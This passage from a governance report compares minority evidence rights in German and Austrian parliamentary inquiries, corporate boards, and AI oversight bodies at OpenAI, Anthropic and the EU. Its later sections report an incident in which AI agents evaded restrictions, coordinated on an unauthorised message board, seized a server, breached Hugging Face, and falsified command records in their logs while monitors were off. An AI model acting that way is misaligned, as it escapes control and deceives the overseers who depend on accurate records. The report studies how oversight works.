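The opposition demanded 13 of the 20 inquiries, or 65%. Two of the figures behind that total differ from a more detailed list, the Bundestag's *Untersuchungsausschüsse* (2016), but the differences cancel out, so the total seems sound. In that list, the Social Democrats, then in opposition, requested two inquiries in the 1990–1994 term, not one, and the governing parties, not the opposition, requested the only inquiry of the 1998–2002 term, on party donations. Feldkamp (2018) warns in *Deutscher Bundestag 1998 bis 2017/18* that the terms also differ in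 length; the one that began in 2002 lasted only three years.

A joint request can hide a minority's influence. In 1993 the Social Democrats in the Bundestag asked for an inquiry into HIV infections from blood products. The governing parties responded with their own motion, and parliament then set up the inquiry on a motion from both sides. Much the same happened in 1995 over smuggled plutonium. Both times the Social Democrats held more than a quarter of the seats, so the governing parties could not have prevented an inquiry, but they could influence the wording of the request by joining it. In 2022 the governing parties and the opposition Christian Democrats proposed an inquiry into the withdrawal from Afghanistan (Bundestag, *Einsetzung des 1. Untersuchungsausschusses der 20. Wahlperiode*, 2022). The Christian Democrats again had enough members to force one alone. It is impossible to tell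 from the records whether the governing parties wanted these inquiries or joined because they could not stop them.

Small opposition parties often acted together. From 2005 to 2021 none of them had a quarter of the seats, yet the opposition demanded 8 of the 12 inquiries, compared with 5 of 8 in the four terms before. Three of the inquiries it demanded from 2005 to 2021 date from the 2013–2017 term, when the whole opposition held less than a quarter of the seats and relied on the temporary rule that let 120 members demand an inquiry. Cancik says that opposition seems at first sight to have worked quite well in that term, but that such figures mean little without first deciding what an effective opposition should achieve.

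The number of minor interpellations rose much faster than the number of inquiries. In 2017–2021 the opposition submitted about eight a day. Each of the four opposition parties submitted more than 1,600, and the liberal FDP submitted the most. The opposition elected in 2025, which is too divided to force an inquiry, had submitted 1,052 by 12 December of that year, according to the Bundestag's *Statistik der Parlamentarischen Initiativen* (2025).

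A safety committee that lets each member make requests alone probably need not expect a similar number of them, because parties ask many of these questions for publicity, and a member who reads logs in confidence gets no publicity. The number of questions also does not show how much the opposition learned. The government answered 1,809 of 1,813 minor interpellations in 1998–2002, but the statistics do not record whether the answers were complete.

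The number of sittings is a rough measure of how much time an inquiry takes. Among the inquiries that ended by 2015, the nine that the opposition requested took between 23 and 183 sittings, with a median of 54. The three joint inquiries took 46, 76 and 80, and the governing parties' inquiry into party donations took 125. The longest inquiry, on an East German foreign-trade organisation, met for almost three years, and the shortest, on the bank Hypo Real Estate, lasted five months. The comparison is weak with so few cases, but it does not suggest that minorities drag out their inquiries more than majorities do.

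### Austria before and after 2015

Until 2015, only a majority of Austria's National Council could set up a committee of inquiry. Parlament Österreich's *Untersuchungsausschuss* (2021) lists nine committees between October 1988 and the reform, or about one every three years. After the reform also gave the power to a quarter of the members, six began in less than seven years.

The increase looks smaller in context. Five of the nine earlier inquiries began in the ten years before the reform, so the rate was already one every two years. Two of the six later inquiries investigated the same purchase of Eurofighter jets. The first ended after six months, when parliament cut its own term short, and the next parliament opened the second. The median length of completed inquiries also rose from about eight months to about 17, which could mean more thorough work or more obstruction.

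Changes in the party system may also explain part of the increase. According to Konrath's *Parlamentarische Opposition in Österreich*, only three parties held seats in the National Council until 1986. Then the Greens won their first seats and the far-right FPÖ grew. Both had little role in the bargaining between business and labour groups that settled many policies, so they had to rely on parliament. By 2013 there were six parties, and the governing coalition had too few seats to change the constitution without opposition votes. A stronger opposition could therefore have led to both the reform and the additional inquiries.

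Even if the reform caused every additional inquiry, the list would not show that parliament learned more. It gives titles and dates, but not which documents the committees obtained or what they established. Similarly, counting the safety committee's requests for logs would not show whether anyone received the failed runs.

Fallend (2000), in *Demokratische Kontrolle oder Inquisition?*, notes that Germany, Greece and Portugal were then the only western European countries where a minority could force an inquiry, and that they were among the countries that had held inquiries more often since 1945. But inquiries rarely led to a minister losing their job. He names three countries where one did, the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland, and all three required a majority to open an inquiry.

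Minority inquiries could succeed less often on average than majority inquiries even if minorities investigate just as well. Members of the governing parties may agree to an inquiry only when the evidence against a minister is already strong, whereas a minority can also pursue weaker suspicions. A minority's inquiries could still uncover problems that nobody would otherwise have investigated.

### Evidence of abuse

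Critics say that minority inquiries serve parties more than the truth. Fallend's study of the 13 inquiries Austria held between 1945 and 2000 partly supports them. He found that party interests overlaid parliament's oversight, especially in the later period, when parties competed harder and the media played a larger role. One critic he quotes compared some committees to a tribunal with a majority of prosecutors, a minority of judges and nobody for the defence. Chancellor Franz Vranitzky called his own questioning an inquisition. However, all 13 inquiries took place under majority rule, so a minority right cannot have caused the behaviour these critics disliked.

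More recent complaints concern the volume and scope of demands. In a May 2025 debate (Parlament Österreich, 2025), a speaker asked how carefully members could be using written questions if they submitted 827 in one day. That July, members argued over a demand for a single inquiry into both the death of Christian Pilnacek, a senior justice official, and the government's Covid measures. The constitution allows an inquiry only into a specific, completed matter. In another transcript (Parlament Österreich, 2025), a speaker who saw no connection between the two subjects wanted to leave the question to the Constitutional Court. These were arguments between political opponents, not findings of abuse, but they show that members can overload a body while meeting its threshold, either by sending many small requests or by combining unrelated subjects in a large one.

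In a speech published by Parlament Österreich, a member complained that the court can review the subject of an inquiry only if parliament's rules committee has rejected a minority's demand. If the committee accepts the demand, or a majority sets up the inquiry itself, nobody can ask the court whether the inquiry is lawful. A company that let a referee rule only on refused requests would have the same gap, although managers could presumably refuse a request in order to get a ruling.

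The German tables and the Austrian list do not record leaks or spending, so they cannot be used to estimate how often minority inquiries expose secrets. Exposure is likely to worry an AI company more than the number of meetings. Parliamentary experience would be an uncertain guide even with such data, because politicians can gain votes by leaking, an incentive that members of an AI oversight committee do not have.

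### What directors ask for in board meetings

Company boards usually meet in private, so researchers often have to infer what directors do from public events such as the dismissal of a chief executive. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) instead uses complete, uncensored minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover one year per company between 2007 and 2009 and record what each person said, filling 4,758 pages from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

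The researchers read the minutes and classified 2,459 items by hand, 1,422 as decisions and 1,037 as updates. For each item, they noted whether the board asked for further information or another update, and whether it took an initiative, which could range from revising a few details of a lease to writing a new policy. For decisions, they recorded whether the board followed management's proposal and whether any director voted against the others or abstained.

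| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| Board asked for further information or an update | 8% of items |
| Board took an initiative | 8.1% of items |
| Board partly or wholly disagreed with the chief executive in a vote | 2.5% of cases (3.3% in the paper's abstract) |
| Directors did not vote unanimously | 3.3% of cases |
| Board had more than one option to choose from | 1% of items |

Boards asked for more information about three times as often as they voted against management. They did so on 8% of 2,459 items, which is nearly 200 requests, or about one for every two meetings. In 63% of meetings, the board asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal. Asking for evidence was an ordinary part of these boards' work and did not usually accompany opposition to management.

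The study provides little evidence about minorities, because Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach coded requests as coming from the board. In the running example, a single question that management answered at once would count the same as a demand that two members forced through against three colleagues. The main codes also do not record whether the answer was complete. Questions that members decided not to ask would not appear in the data, and the chief executive's presence at virtually every meeting may have discouraged some.

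Israeli state companies are also unusual. Ministers appoint the directors, who earn only a few hundred dollars per meeting. Their reappointment does not depend on their own performance or the company's. The researchers reply that these boards resemble those of listed companies in size and composition, and that directors elsewhere have described similar behaviour in interviews.

### What happens to directors who dissent

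Directors may not use a right to demand evidence if they expect to suffer for disagreeing with colleagues. The most relevant studies come from China. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) examined how individual independent directors of public companies voted between 2004 and 2012. It compared directors on the same board as they considered the same proposals, which rules out the possibility that dissenters just happen to sit on the boards of badly run companies.

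Directors with more reason to care about their careers, judged by their age and reputation, were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later gained more seats on other boards and were less likely to be punished by regulators. This counts against the view that dissent reliably ruins a career. It does not prove that dissent earned them the seats, since able directors may be both more willing to object and more in demand.

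Another study of Chinese companies, *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, was less encouraging. It found that directors who issued formal opinions with reservations gained nothing from doing so in the long run, although investors valued such oversight. A possible reason is that controlling shareholders, who often decide who can sit on the board, prefer directors who make less trouble. *Courtesy calls for reciprocity* adds that directors who especially valued their appointment acted less independently in return. Whether directors benefit from dissent may therefore depend on who controls appointments. Members of a safety committee chosen by the chief executive have reason to be cautious about demanding logs, even if the rules protect their right to do so.

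Jiang and colleagues conclude that dissent improved companies mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators learned of it and reacted. If a safety committee keeps its disagreements secret, these outsiders cannot react, and a member who was right to object gains no reputation from it. Dissent would then have to work by persuading the other members, and the Chinese evidence does not show whether it can.

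### Demands that leave no record

Every count in this section has the same selection problem because it includes only the demands people made, not those they settled beforehand or never attempted. Suppose that, at each of two companies, safety committee members want records on 20 occasions in a year.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Managers hand over the records after a phone call | 18 | 0 |
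| Members expect a refusal and never ask | 0 | 18 |
| Members make a formal demand | 2 | 2 |
| Company meets the formal demand | 1 | 1 |

Members obtained the records 19 times at Company A and once at Company B, but each company's files show two formal demands and one success. Someone who saw only the files might conclude that the right was equally weak, or equally unnecessary, at both companies.

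Real parliaments have cases of both kinds. The joint German inquiries of 1993 and 1995 may have been settlements, reached because the Social Democrats could have forced an inquiry. The Federal Constitutional Court recognised that a government may also disclose more to avoid an inquiry, and Fallend calls the threat of one a "rod in the window". By contrast, Cancik notes that members of the Bundestag discussed a sixth inquiry in the 2013–2017 term, into the case of Anis Amri, who carried out the 2016 attack on a Berlin Christmas market, but did not set one up. That term's statistics therefore do not include it. The Bundestag's detailed list records some formal failures, such as a Green motion for an inquiry that parliament rejected in 1991, but not the motions that small parties never bothered to write.

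A strong right can look like a failure when judged by the proportion of demands that succeed. If a company hands over routine logs without argument because it knows it would lose, only the hardest disputes remain, and it may win many of them. The proportion could then fall even though members see far more evidence than before.

To distinguish Company A from Company B, a researcher would need a record of both formal and informal requests, including those that members withdrew. That record would not cover the 18 occasions at Company B when nobody made a request, so the researcher would also have to interview members in confidence about what they had wanted to see.

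## What the founding documents of AI oversight bodies grant

The charter, contract or law that set up an AI oversight body determines whether a member can formally demand evidence. Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier started the discussion of how to write such documents in 2023 with a paper on designing an AI ethics board. They asked what the board should be responsible for, what legal form it should take, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions and what resources it needs. A minority right to evidence concerns both decision-making and resources, because it is a voting rule that determines what members can read.

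OpenAI's answers are partly public because the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed its restructuring in 2025 and obtained written commitments. The table compares OpenAI's answers with those for Anthropic, whose Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of its directors, and for the scientific panel that advises the European Union on general-purpose AI models.

| Body | Who appoints its members | Who may demand records | Who may order an investigation | Who can refuse |
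|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Unpublished, except that the chair receives what the company's board receives | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Not stated in the 2025 memorandum | The board, for what the nonprofit reasonably requires from the company; each director, for the nonprofit's own records | Not stated in the memorandum | The company can object, but the board's decision prevails |
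| Anthropic's board | The Trust and other shareholders | Each director, under Delaware law | The board, normally by majority | The company, unless a court orders it to comply |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | The Commission, which may act on the panel's request | The EU's AI Office, which may act on the panel's alert | The Commission can decline the panel's request; a developer that refuses the Commission risks a fine |

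### A committee between two boards

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Its first members included Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024), the chief executive whose decisions the committee would review.

That September, OpenAI announced a more independent version of the committee, without Altman, in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Company leaders would brief them on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release. Members would also meet regularly with staff from the safety and security teams, which gave them a source of information besides management. But OpenAI did not explain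 whether a member could ask those staff for a log that management had left out.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the terms on which the state agreed not to object. The committee stayed with the Foundation, which appoints OpenAI Group's directors. On safety and security, clause 8 requires those directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

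The two boards have almost the same members. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all of the Foundation's eight directors at the time except Kolter would also sit on the company's board, to avoid "fragmented governance". In July 2026 the Foundation added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its own board and to the committee. If nobody has left, the Foundation now has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board, and the committee has five members.

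Christiano's appointment probably fulfills another commitment. Clause 14 required that, within a year, at least one "current" Foundation director besides the committee's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano seems to qualify because he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. But OpenAI had described having an existing director leave the company's board. Adding a new director met the required number without reducing how many of the others sit on both boards, and the Foundation did not present his appointment as fulfilling clause 14.

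Christiano's arrival makes the committee's voting rule more important. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put his subjective probability of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. A member with his background may see a problem in a summary that the others overlook. If the committee decides by a majority of its five members, he needs two colleagues to agree before it asks for the logs. He may well get their support, since he wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took these issues.

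### The power to halt a release

Under clause 11, the committee can require the company to reduce a model's risks and can halt the model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. Clause 9 also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

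A committee that can stop a release can usually get evidence, because it can withhold approval until the logs arrive. Kolter has testified that his committee's requests for more data delayed several models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a project by staff of two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring. But only the committee as a whole has this leverage. In the running example, the three members who find the summary sufficient would also vote for the release, so the other two cannot withhold approval.

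The power to override OpenAI's thresholds also depends on evidence. If management reported that a model stayed below the threshold for dangerous hacking, the members would need some reason to think the test or the threshold had missed something before halting the model. Management would be unlikely to write a reassuring summary if it had found such a reason, so the members would have to look in other records, such as the log showing that the model ran out of steps.

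OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules. Under Delaware's default rule, more than half of a board committee's members must attend a meeting, and a majority of those present decides. If only three of the five members attended, two could order the logs or reject the request. Two concerned members could therefore get the logs at that meeting but be outvoted if all five attended. Whoever schedules the meetings would have some influence over the result.

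### What the chair receives

The memorandum gives only one committee member, the chair, a personal right to information. Under clause 10, the chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives everything regularly shared with the board, along with any additional information the board gets about AI safety and security. None of this requires a vote or a request from the chair.

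Clause 10 gives the chair access only to what someone has already sent to the company's board. If management gives the board a two-page summary, the chair gets only that summary. The chair cannot get a log on an engineer's server until someone sends it to the board. Management can therefore limit what the chair sees by telling the board less. The clause also does not require the chair to share anything with the rest of the committee.

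In practice, the other members may already have the same papers. OpenAI's account of the new structure lists D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as directors of the company, so they receive its board papers. Christiano will presumably see them as an observer, although the Foundation's announcement did not list his rights. All five would then have the same information, though it might not include the logs.

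Kolter and Christiano, the two members most independent of the company, may have the weakest legal claim to its test logs because they are directors only of its parent, the Foundation. Their seats are safer, however, because the company's other shareholders cannot vote them out. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that those shareholders can remove the company's own directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. They could use that power against a director they thought was delaying profitable releases.

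### Access to staff and models

Clause 13 of the memorandum, on resources, gives the Foundation its broadest claim to evidence. The company must provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the services and resources it reasonably requires to support its mission. Examples include advanced research, AI models, technical tools and the company's employees. If the two organisations cannot agree on what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. A services agreement puts these duties into a contract, which the company cannot end without the Foundation's written consent.

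Clause 13 does not mention test logs, but its list of examples is not complete, and a nonprofit that oversees safety could reasonably need the logs. Access to models and staff could also produce new evidence. The Foundation might ask engineers to repeat the invented hacking test with the monitor on and a higher step limit, which a director who can only inspect existing records could not require. The company might reply that the clause is meant for the Foundation's charitable programmes. It could also insist on restrictions, because any access to advanced research must preserve the value of the company's intellectual property.

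Two outvoted committee members would still have to win a vote of the larger board, which would take six votes with all 11 directors present. Even all five committee members would be one vote short without another director's support. Nine of the 11 directors also owe duties to the company whose records they would be demanding. The Foundation's board may have delegated these decisions to the committee, in which case three votes might be enough, but any such delegation is not public.

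The Foundation's finances could also make some directors reluctant to look for problems. At the restructuring, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and the right to significantly more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. Clause 8 requires the committee's members to disregard shareholders' interests, but members who accept a reassuring summary without question don't have to weigh money against safety.

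Part-time members also need help to use the records they get. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff to support its oversight of the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. To find two worrying attempts among 40 log files, members without their own staff might have to ask the engineers who ran the tests.

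### What OpenAI has not published

The Foundation's board defined the committee's authority in a written consent dated 15 September 2024. Clause 9 of the memorandum quotes only a short passage from it, about "overseeing and reviewing" safety and security processes and practices. According to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 OpenAI had not published the consent, the contract behind the committee's approval right, or the services agreement. The attorney general is entitled to the approval contract, so someone outside OpenAI should have seen it.

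Any of these documents could already give a minority the right to compel evidence. The consent might let each member request records from staff, or it might require every request to go through the chair. OpenAI has also not publicly explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter. A company that wanted to refuse a request could argue that it fell outside the committee's authority, as the majority did on the German party donations committee. Publishing the consent would reveal little that could help an attacker, because it describes the committee's powers and not the models' weaknesses.

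The memorandum, OpenAI's 2024 update and its description of the new structure do not give a minority of the committee the power to compel evidence. Neither does OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with California's AI safety law and the EU code. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft review safety through their own internal bodies, which may work under different rules.

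Under the framework, OpenAI presents material changes to the committee "for oversight". In 2024 the company promised a safety framework that the committee would approve. That may have been a different framework, since OpenAI also has an older Preparedness Framework for deciding when a model is safe to release. But members who can only comment on the rules have less say than members who approve them over which tests the company must run and which records it must keep.

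The framework is more useful as a guide to what members could request. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. It also prepares a safety report for each covered model and investigates the cause, scope and impact of safety incidents. A member could ask for the written justification of one model's release, which is hard to misunderstand and less likely to start an argument about scope than a request for "everything relevant" would be. If the justification depends on a monitor, the member could ask whether the monitor was on during the tests.

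The company must also publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year. It had not published one by early September 2026, and the first anniversary of the restructuring falls in late October. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to include when the committee used its powers, how it learned of safety incidents, and what staff and money it received. A count of the committee's requests, and of how many the company met in full, would provide some of the missing evidence on how often members use such powers. It would also answer some of Senator Blumenthal's questions to OpenAI about the committee's part in the Hugging Face investigation.

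### Who could settle a dispute

The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but its only parties are the attorney general and OpenAI, so a committee member who fails to get the logs has no obvious right to sue under it. The attorney general could enforce the committee's authority if OpenAI took it away, but a three-to-two committee vote against reading the logs would leave that authority intact.

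Those two could still take their concerns to the attorney general, who supervises charities and can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties, but they would have to do so without having seen the evidence. A state office is also unlikely to resolve such a complaint in the ten days before the release.

A government can use a lawsuit to obtain records that a committee has never requested. California sued over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General names both the Foundation and the company as defendants and accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. Each side in a civil case can normally demand relevant documents from the other.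 The state's lawyers may therefore obtain logs that some committee members have never read, but only after the harm that a committee is supposed to prevent has occurred.

The committee's rights may also need renewed protection if OpenAI goes public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would continue. Clause 11 guarantees the attorney general notice of changes to the committee's authority, but that notice does not include a power to veto them.

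### Outside assessors and the White House accord

OpenAI has been more specific about what it will show outside assessors. In November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, depending on the evaluation, the four firms can receive unfinished models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and can talk to the engineers responsible. The protocols also cover dispute resolution.

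If an outside organisation can work with this material in a secure room, confidentiality is a poor reason to refuse the same access to a member of OpenAI's own committee. Assessors are also better equipped than part-time directors to interpret what they find. But each assessor works on an agreed subject, such as whether a model might secretly work against its developers, so two committee members worried about a hacking test could not count on any of the four to examine it. They would need the power to put a question to an assessor themselves, or to have one appointed to investigate it.

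In a published statement carried by ITPro, OpenAI said these assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. If the auditor reports only to management or the committee's chair, a minority on the committee might receive only another summary. A company could avoid this by letting any member question the auditor directly and read the full report. Since the auditor would already have examined the records, answering one member's questions would take far less work than a new investigation.

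### Anthropic's directors and trustees

The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is to select board members. In 2023, the company said that the trustees, who have no financial stake in it, would choose a growing share of its board and eventually a majority.

Because Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, each director chosen by the Trust has an individual right to inspect company records, but the trustees do not. The Trust holds a special class of shares, so it could try to use a shareholder's narrower right of inspection, but that right would probably not cover test logs.

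The trustees could still improve the committee's or board's access by choosing directors willing to ask. A director who owes the seat to the Trust also has less reason to fear displeasing management. But a single trustee who suspects a problem must first find a director who agrees.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Commission selects independent experts for the EU's scientific panel. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Its members are outside the companies, so they do not depend on a chief executive for their seats, but they also do not receive board papers. The EU's AI Act gives them two ways to start an inquiry.

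Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The Commission may then investigate, including under Article 92, which allows the AI Office to evaluate the model through technical interfaces or its source code. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation.

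Article 91 covers documents and information. The panel can submit a substantiated request for information it needs for its own tasks, and the Commission may then demand it from the developer. A developer that does not comply, or that supplies misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. These fines are stronger enforcement than anything in OpenAI's memorandum.

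The weak point is the Commission's earlier decision on whether to act. Under both articles, the Commission "may" use its powers after hearing from the panel, much as the European Parliament "may" set up an inquiry that a quarter of its members request. Lowering the number of experts needed for a request would make it easier to ask the Commission, but the Commission could still refuse. A few experts with a well-founded suspicion would gain more from a rule requiring the Commission to forward any request that met the conditions, or to explain within a fixed time why it had refused.

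## Case reports from AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders usually learn how an AI oversight body gets its evidence only when a dispute leads to a lawsuit, an official inquiry or a public quarrel. Most known disputes concern OpenAI, and in the first, the people who lacked information were not an outvoted minority.

### The directors who removed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors supported the decision: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which included only D'Angelo from the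 four who had supported the dismissal.

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the outside directors, based largely on screenshots from another executive, Mira Murati.

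Altman replied that he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people expected it to become so popular. After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman and acted within its discretion, but that his conduct did not require his removal. The firm also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, later wrote that they found Altman highly forthcoming. OpenAI has not published the full review, so outsiders cannot compare its evidence with Toner's account.

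A minority evidence right would not have helped the four directors, because they could already outvote the other two. They said the obstacle was management. Each of them could also have demanded the nonprofit's records alone under Delaware law, but a director would not know to ask about a planned launch they had not heard of. A formal demand would also have warned Altman, and Toner said the four kept their plans secret because they expected him to undermine them if he found out.

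A minority right to compel evidence might have helped OpenAI's three outside directors before Sutskever sided with them, when they were half the board and could not outvote the other half. But as far as is publicly known, they never lost a vote on obtaining evidence.

### The committee's requests for data

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, created six months after the crisis, has had less trouble getting evidence, at least by the account of its chair, Zico Kolter. Not For Private Gain quotes passages from his 2026 testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model, and that many other times its requests for information or more data before its final review had ended up delaying the model. He also said that the committee met no pushback when it used its authority.

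The informal requests caused more delays than the formal ones. They also suggest that the first set of papers often lacked something the members wanted. It is harder to judge how demanding the committee was without knowing how many models it reviewed, how long the delays lasted and what data were missing.

Kolter was describing what the committee did as a whole. It had four members at the time, so under Delaware's default voting rule a request that only two of them supported would have failed on a tie. His testimony would be accurate if all four members agreed on every request, but also if two of them sometimes wanted a log and let the matter drop because the other two did not. A minority evidence right would have made a difference only in the second case, where the two members could have used it to obtain the log.

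### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had several warnings that agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were getting around its restrictions before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and the shorter account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What happened next |
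|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the failure in July did not realise how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | A server failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the server offline and fixed the known weaknesses; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
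| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and linked the activity to the attack the next day |

The staff who judged the June alert may have had good reasons for their decision, since people who test hacking ability expect to see hacking. But no one at the company had seen the May observation, the June alert and the July failure together. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals, and has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

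Evidence from monitoring was also missing. OpenAI has software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used this software on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI estimates that the system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The monitor was also off in the invented hacking test at the start. Reading the log afterwards can reveal what the model did, but too late to warn anyone.

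OpenAI also erased part of the record by accident. When it rebuilt the failed server in early July, it cleared the message board where the agents had been leaving notes for each other. The company had kept a copy of the old server's storage and has since quoted a note that an agent left on 12 May, so at least some of the earlier material survived. But the responders chose to keep that copy. If they had wiped the server without making one, no right to evidence could have recovered the messages.

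OpenAI has said that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee the company's investigation. Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI in September when the committee first heard about the warnings, but the company has not said publicly.

A minority right to compel evidence could have mattered only if someone told the committee about the alert and the decision to let the run continue, because otherwise no member would have had a reason to ask. If the committee had been told on 28 June, some members might have trusted the staff, while one or two asked for the responders' notes and a list of evaluations running without monitors. They would have had nine days before the evaluations resumed, which is enough time if the rules set a short deadline.

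The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. If members could demand evidence only when the committee was deciding on a release, they could not have demanded any about this model.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the models' behaviour after the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their access in detail, which makes this the best documented case of access to an AI developer's records. The researchers report that they worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI had first planned a single two-day visit.

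OpenAI also set the period they could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later, so their evidence covers about one week. The agreed scope left out the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in at OpenAI's systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. The three therefore had no mandate to judge whether staff should have stopped the run on 27 June.

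The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not question the model most involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

Their experience shows how much depends on who selects the sample. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. When they pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. This time the company had searched for any agent that used the main message board. They expanded and revised their report because of the larger set. On the last visit they also learned that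 "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in the agents' project, was part of an agent's name.

Wijk and colleagues thank OpenAI for voluntarily handing over the additional data, but they could not have required OpenAI to do so. A committee member with an enforceable right could have demanded the larger set at the start, along with the June transcripts that the three hardly saw.

In roughly 7% of complete transcripts, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot. They saw no sign of successful tampering on a larger scale but could not rule it out. Many transcripts also lacked a small part of what the agent did, often because its virtual computer had restarted. Anyone who demands an evaluation log may have to ask how the company protects it from the model as well as from the staff.

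The amount of material was another problem, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, so the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, which by itself is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire limited audit. Two part-time committee members with a right to the same files, but no staff or computing budget, would have learned little from them.

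The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. A minority that wanted one would need much more than a right to see existing documents.

### Who decides what assessors may publish

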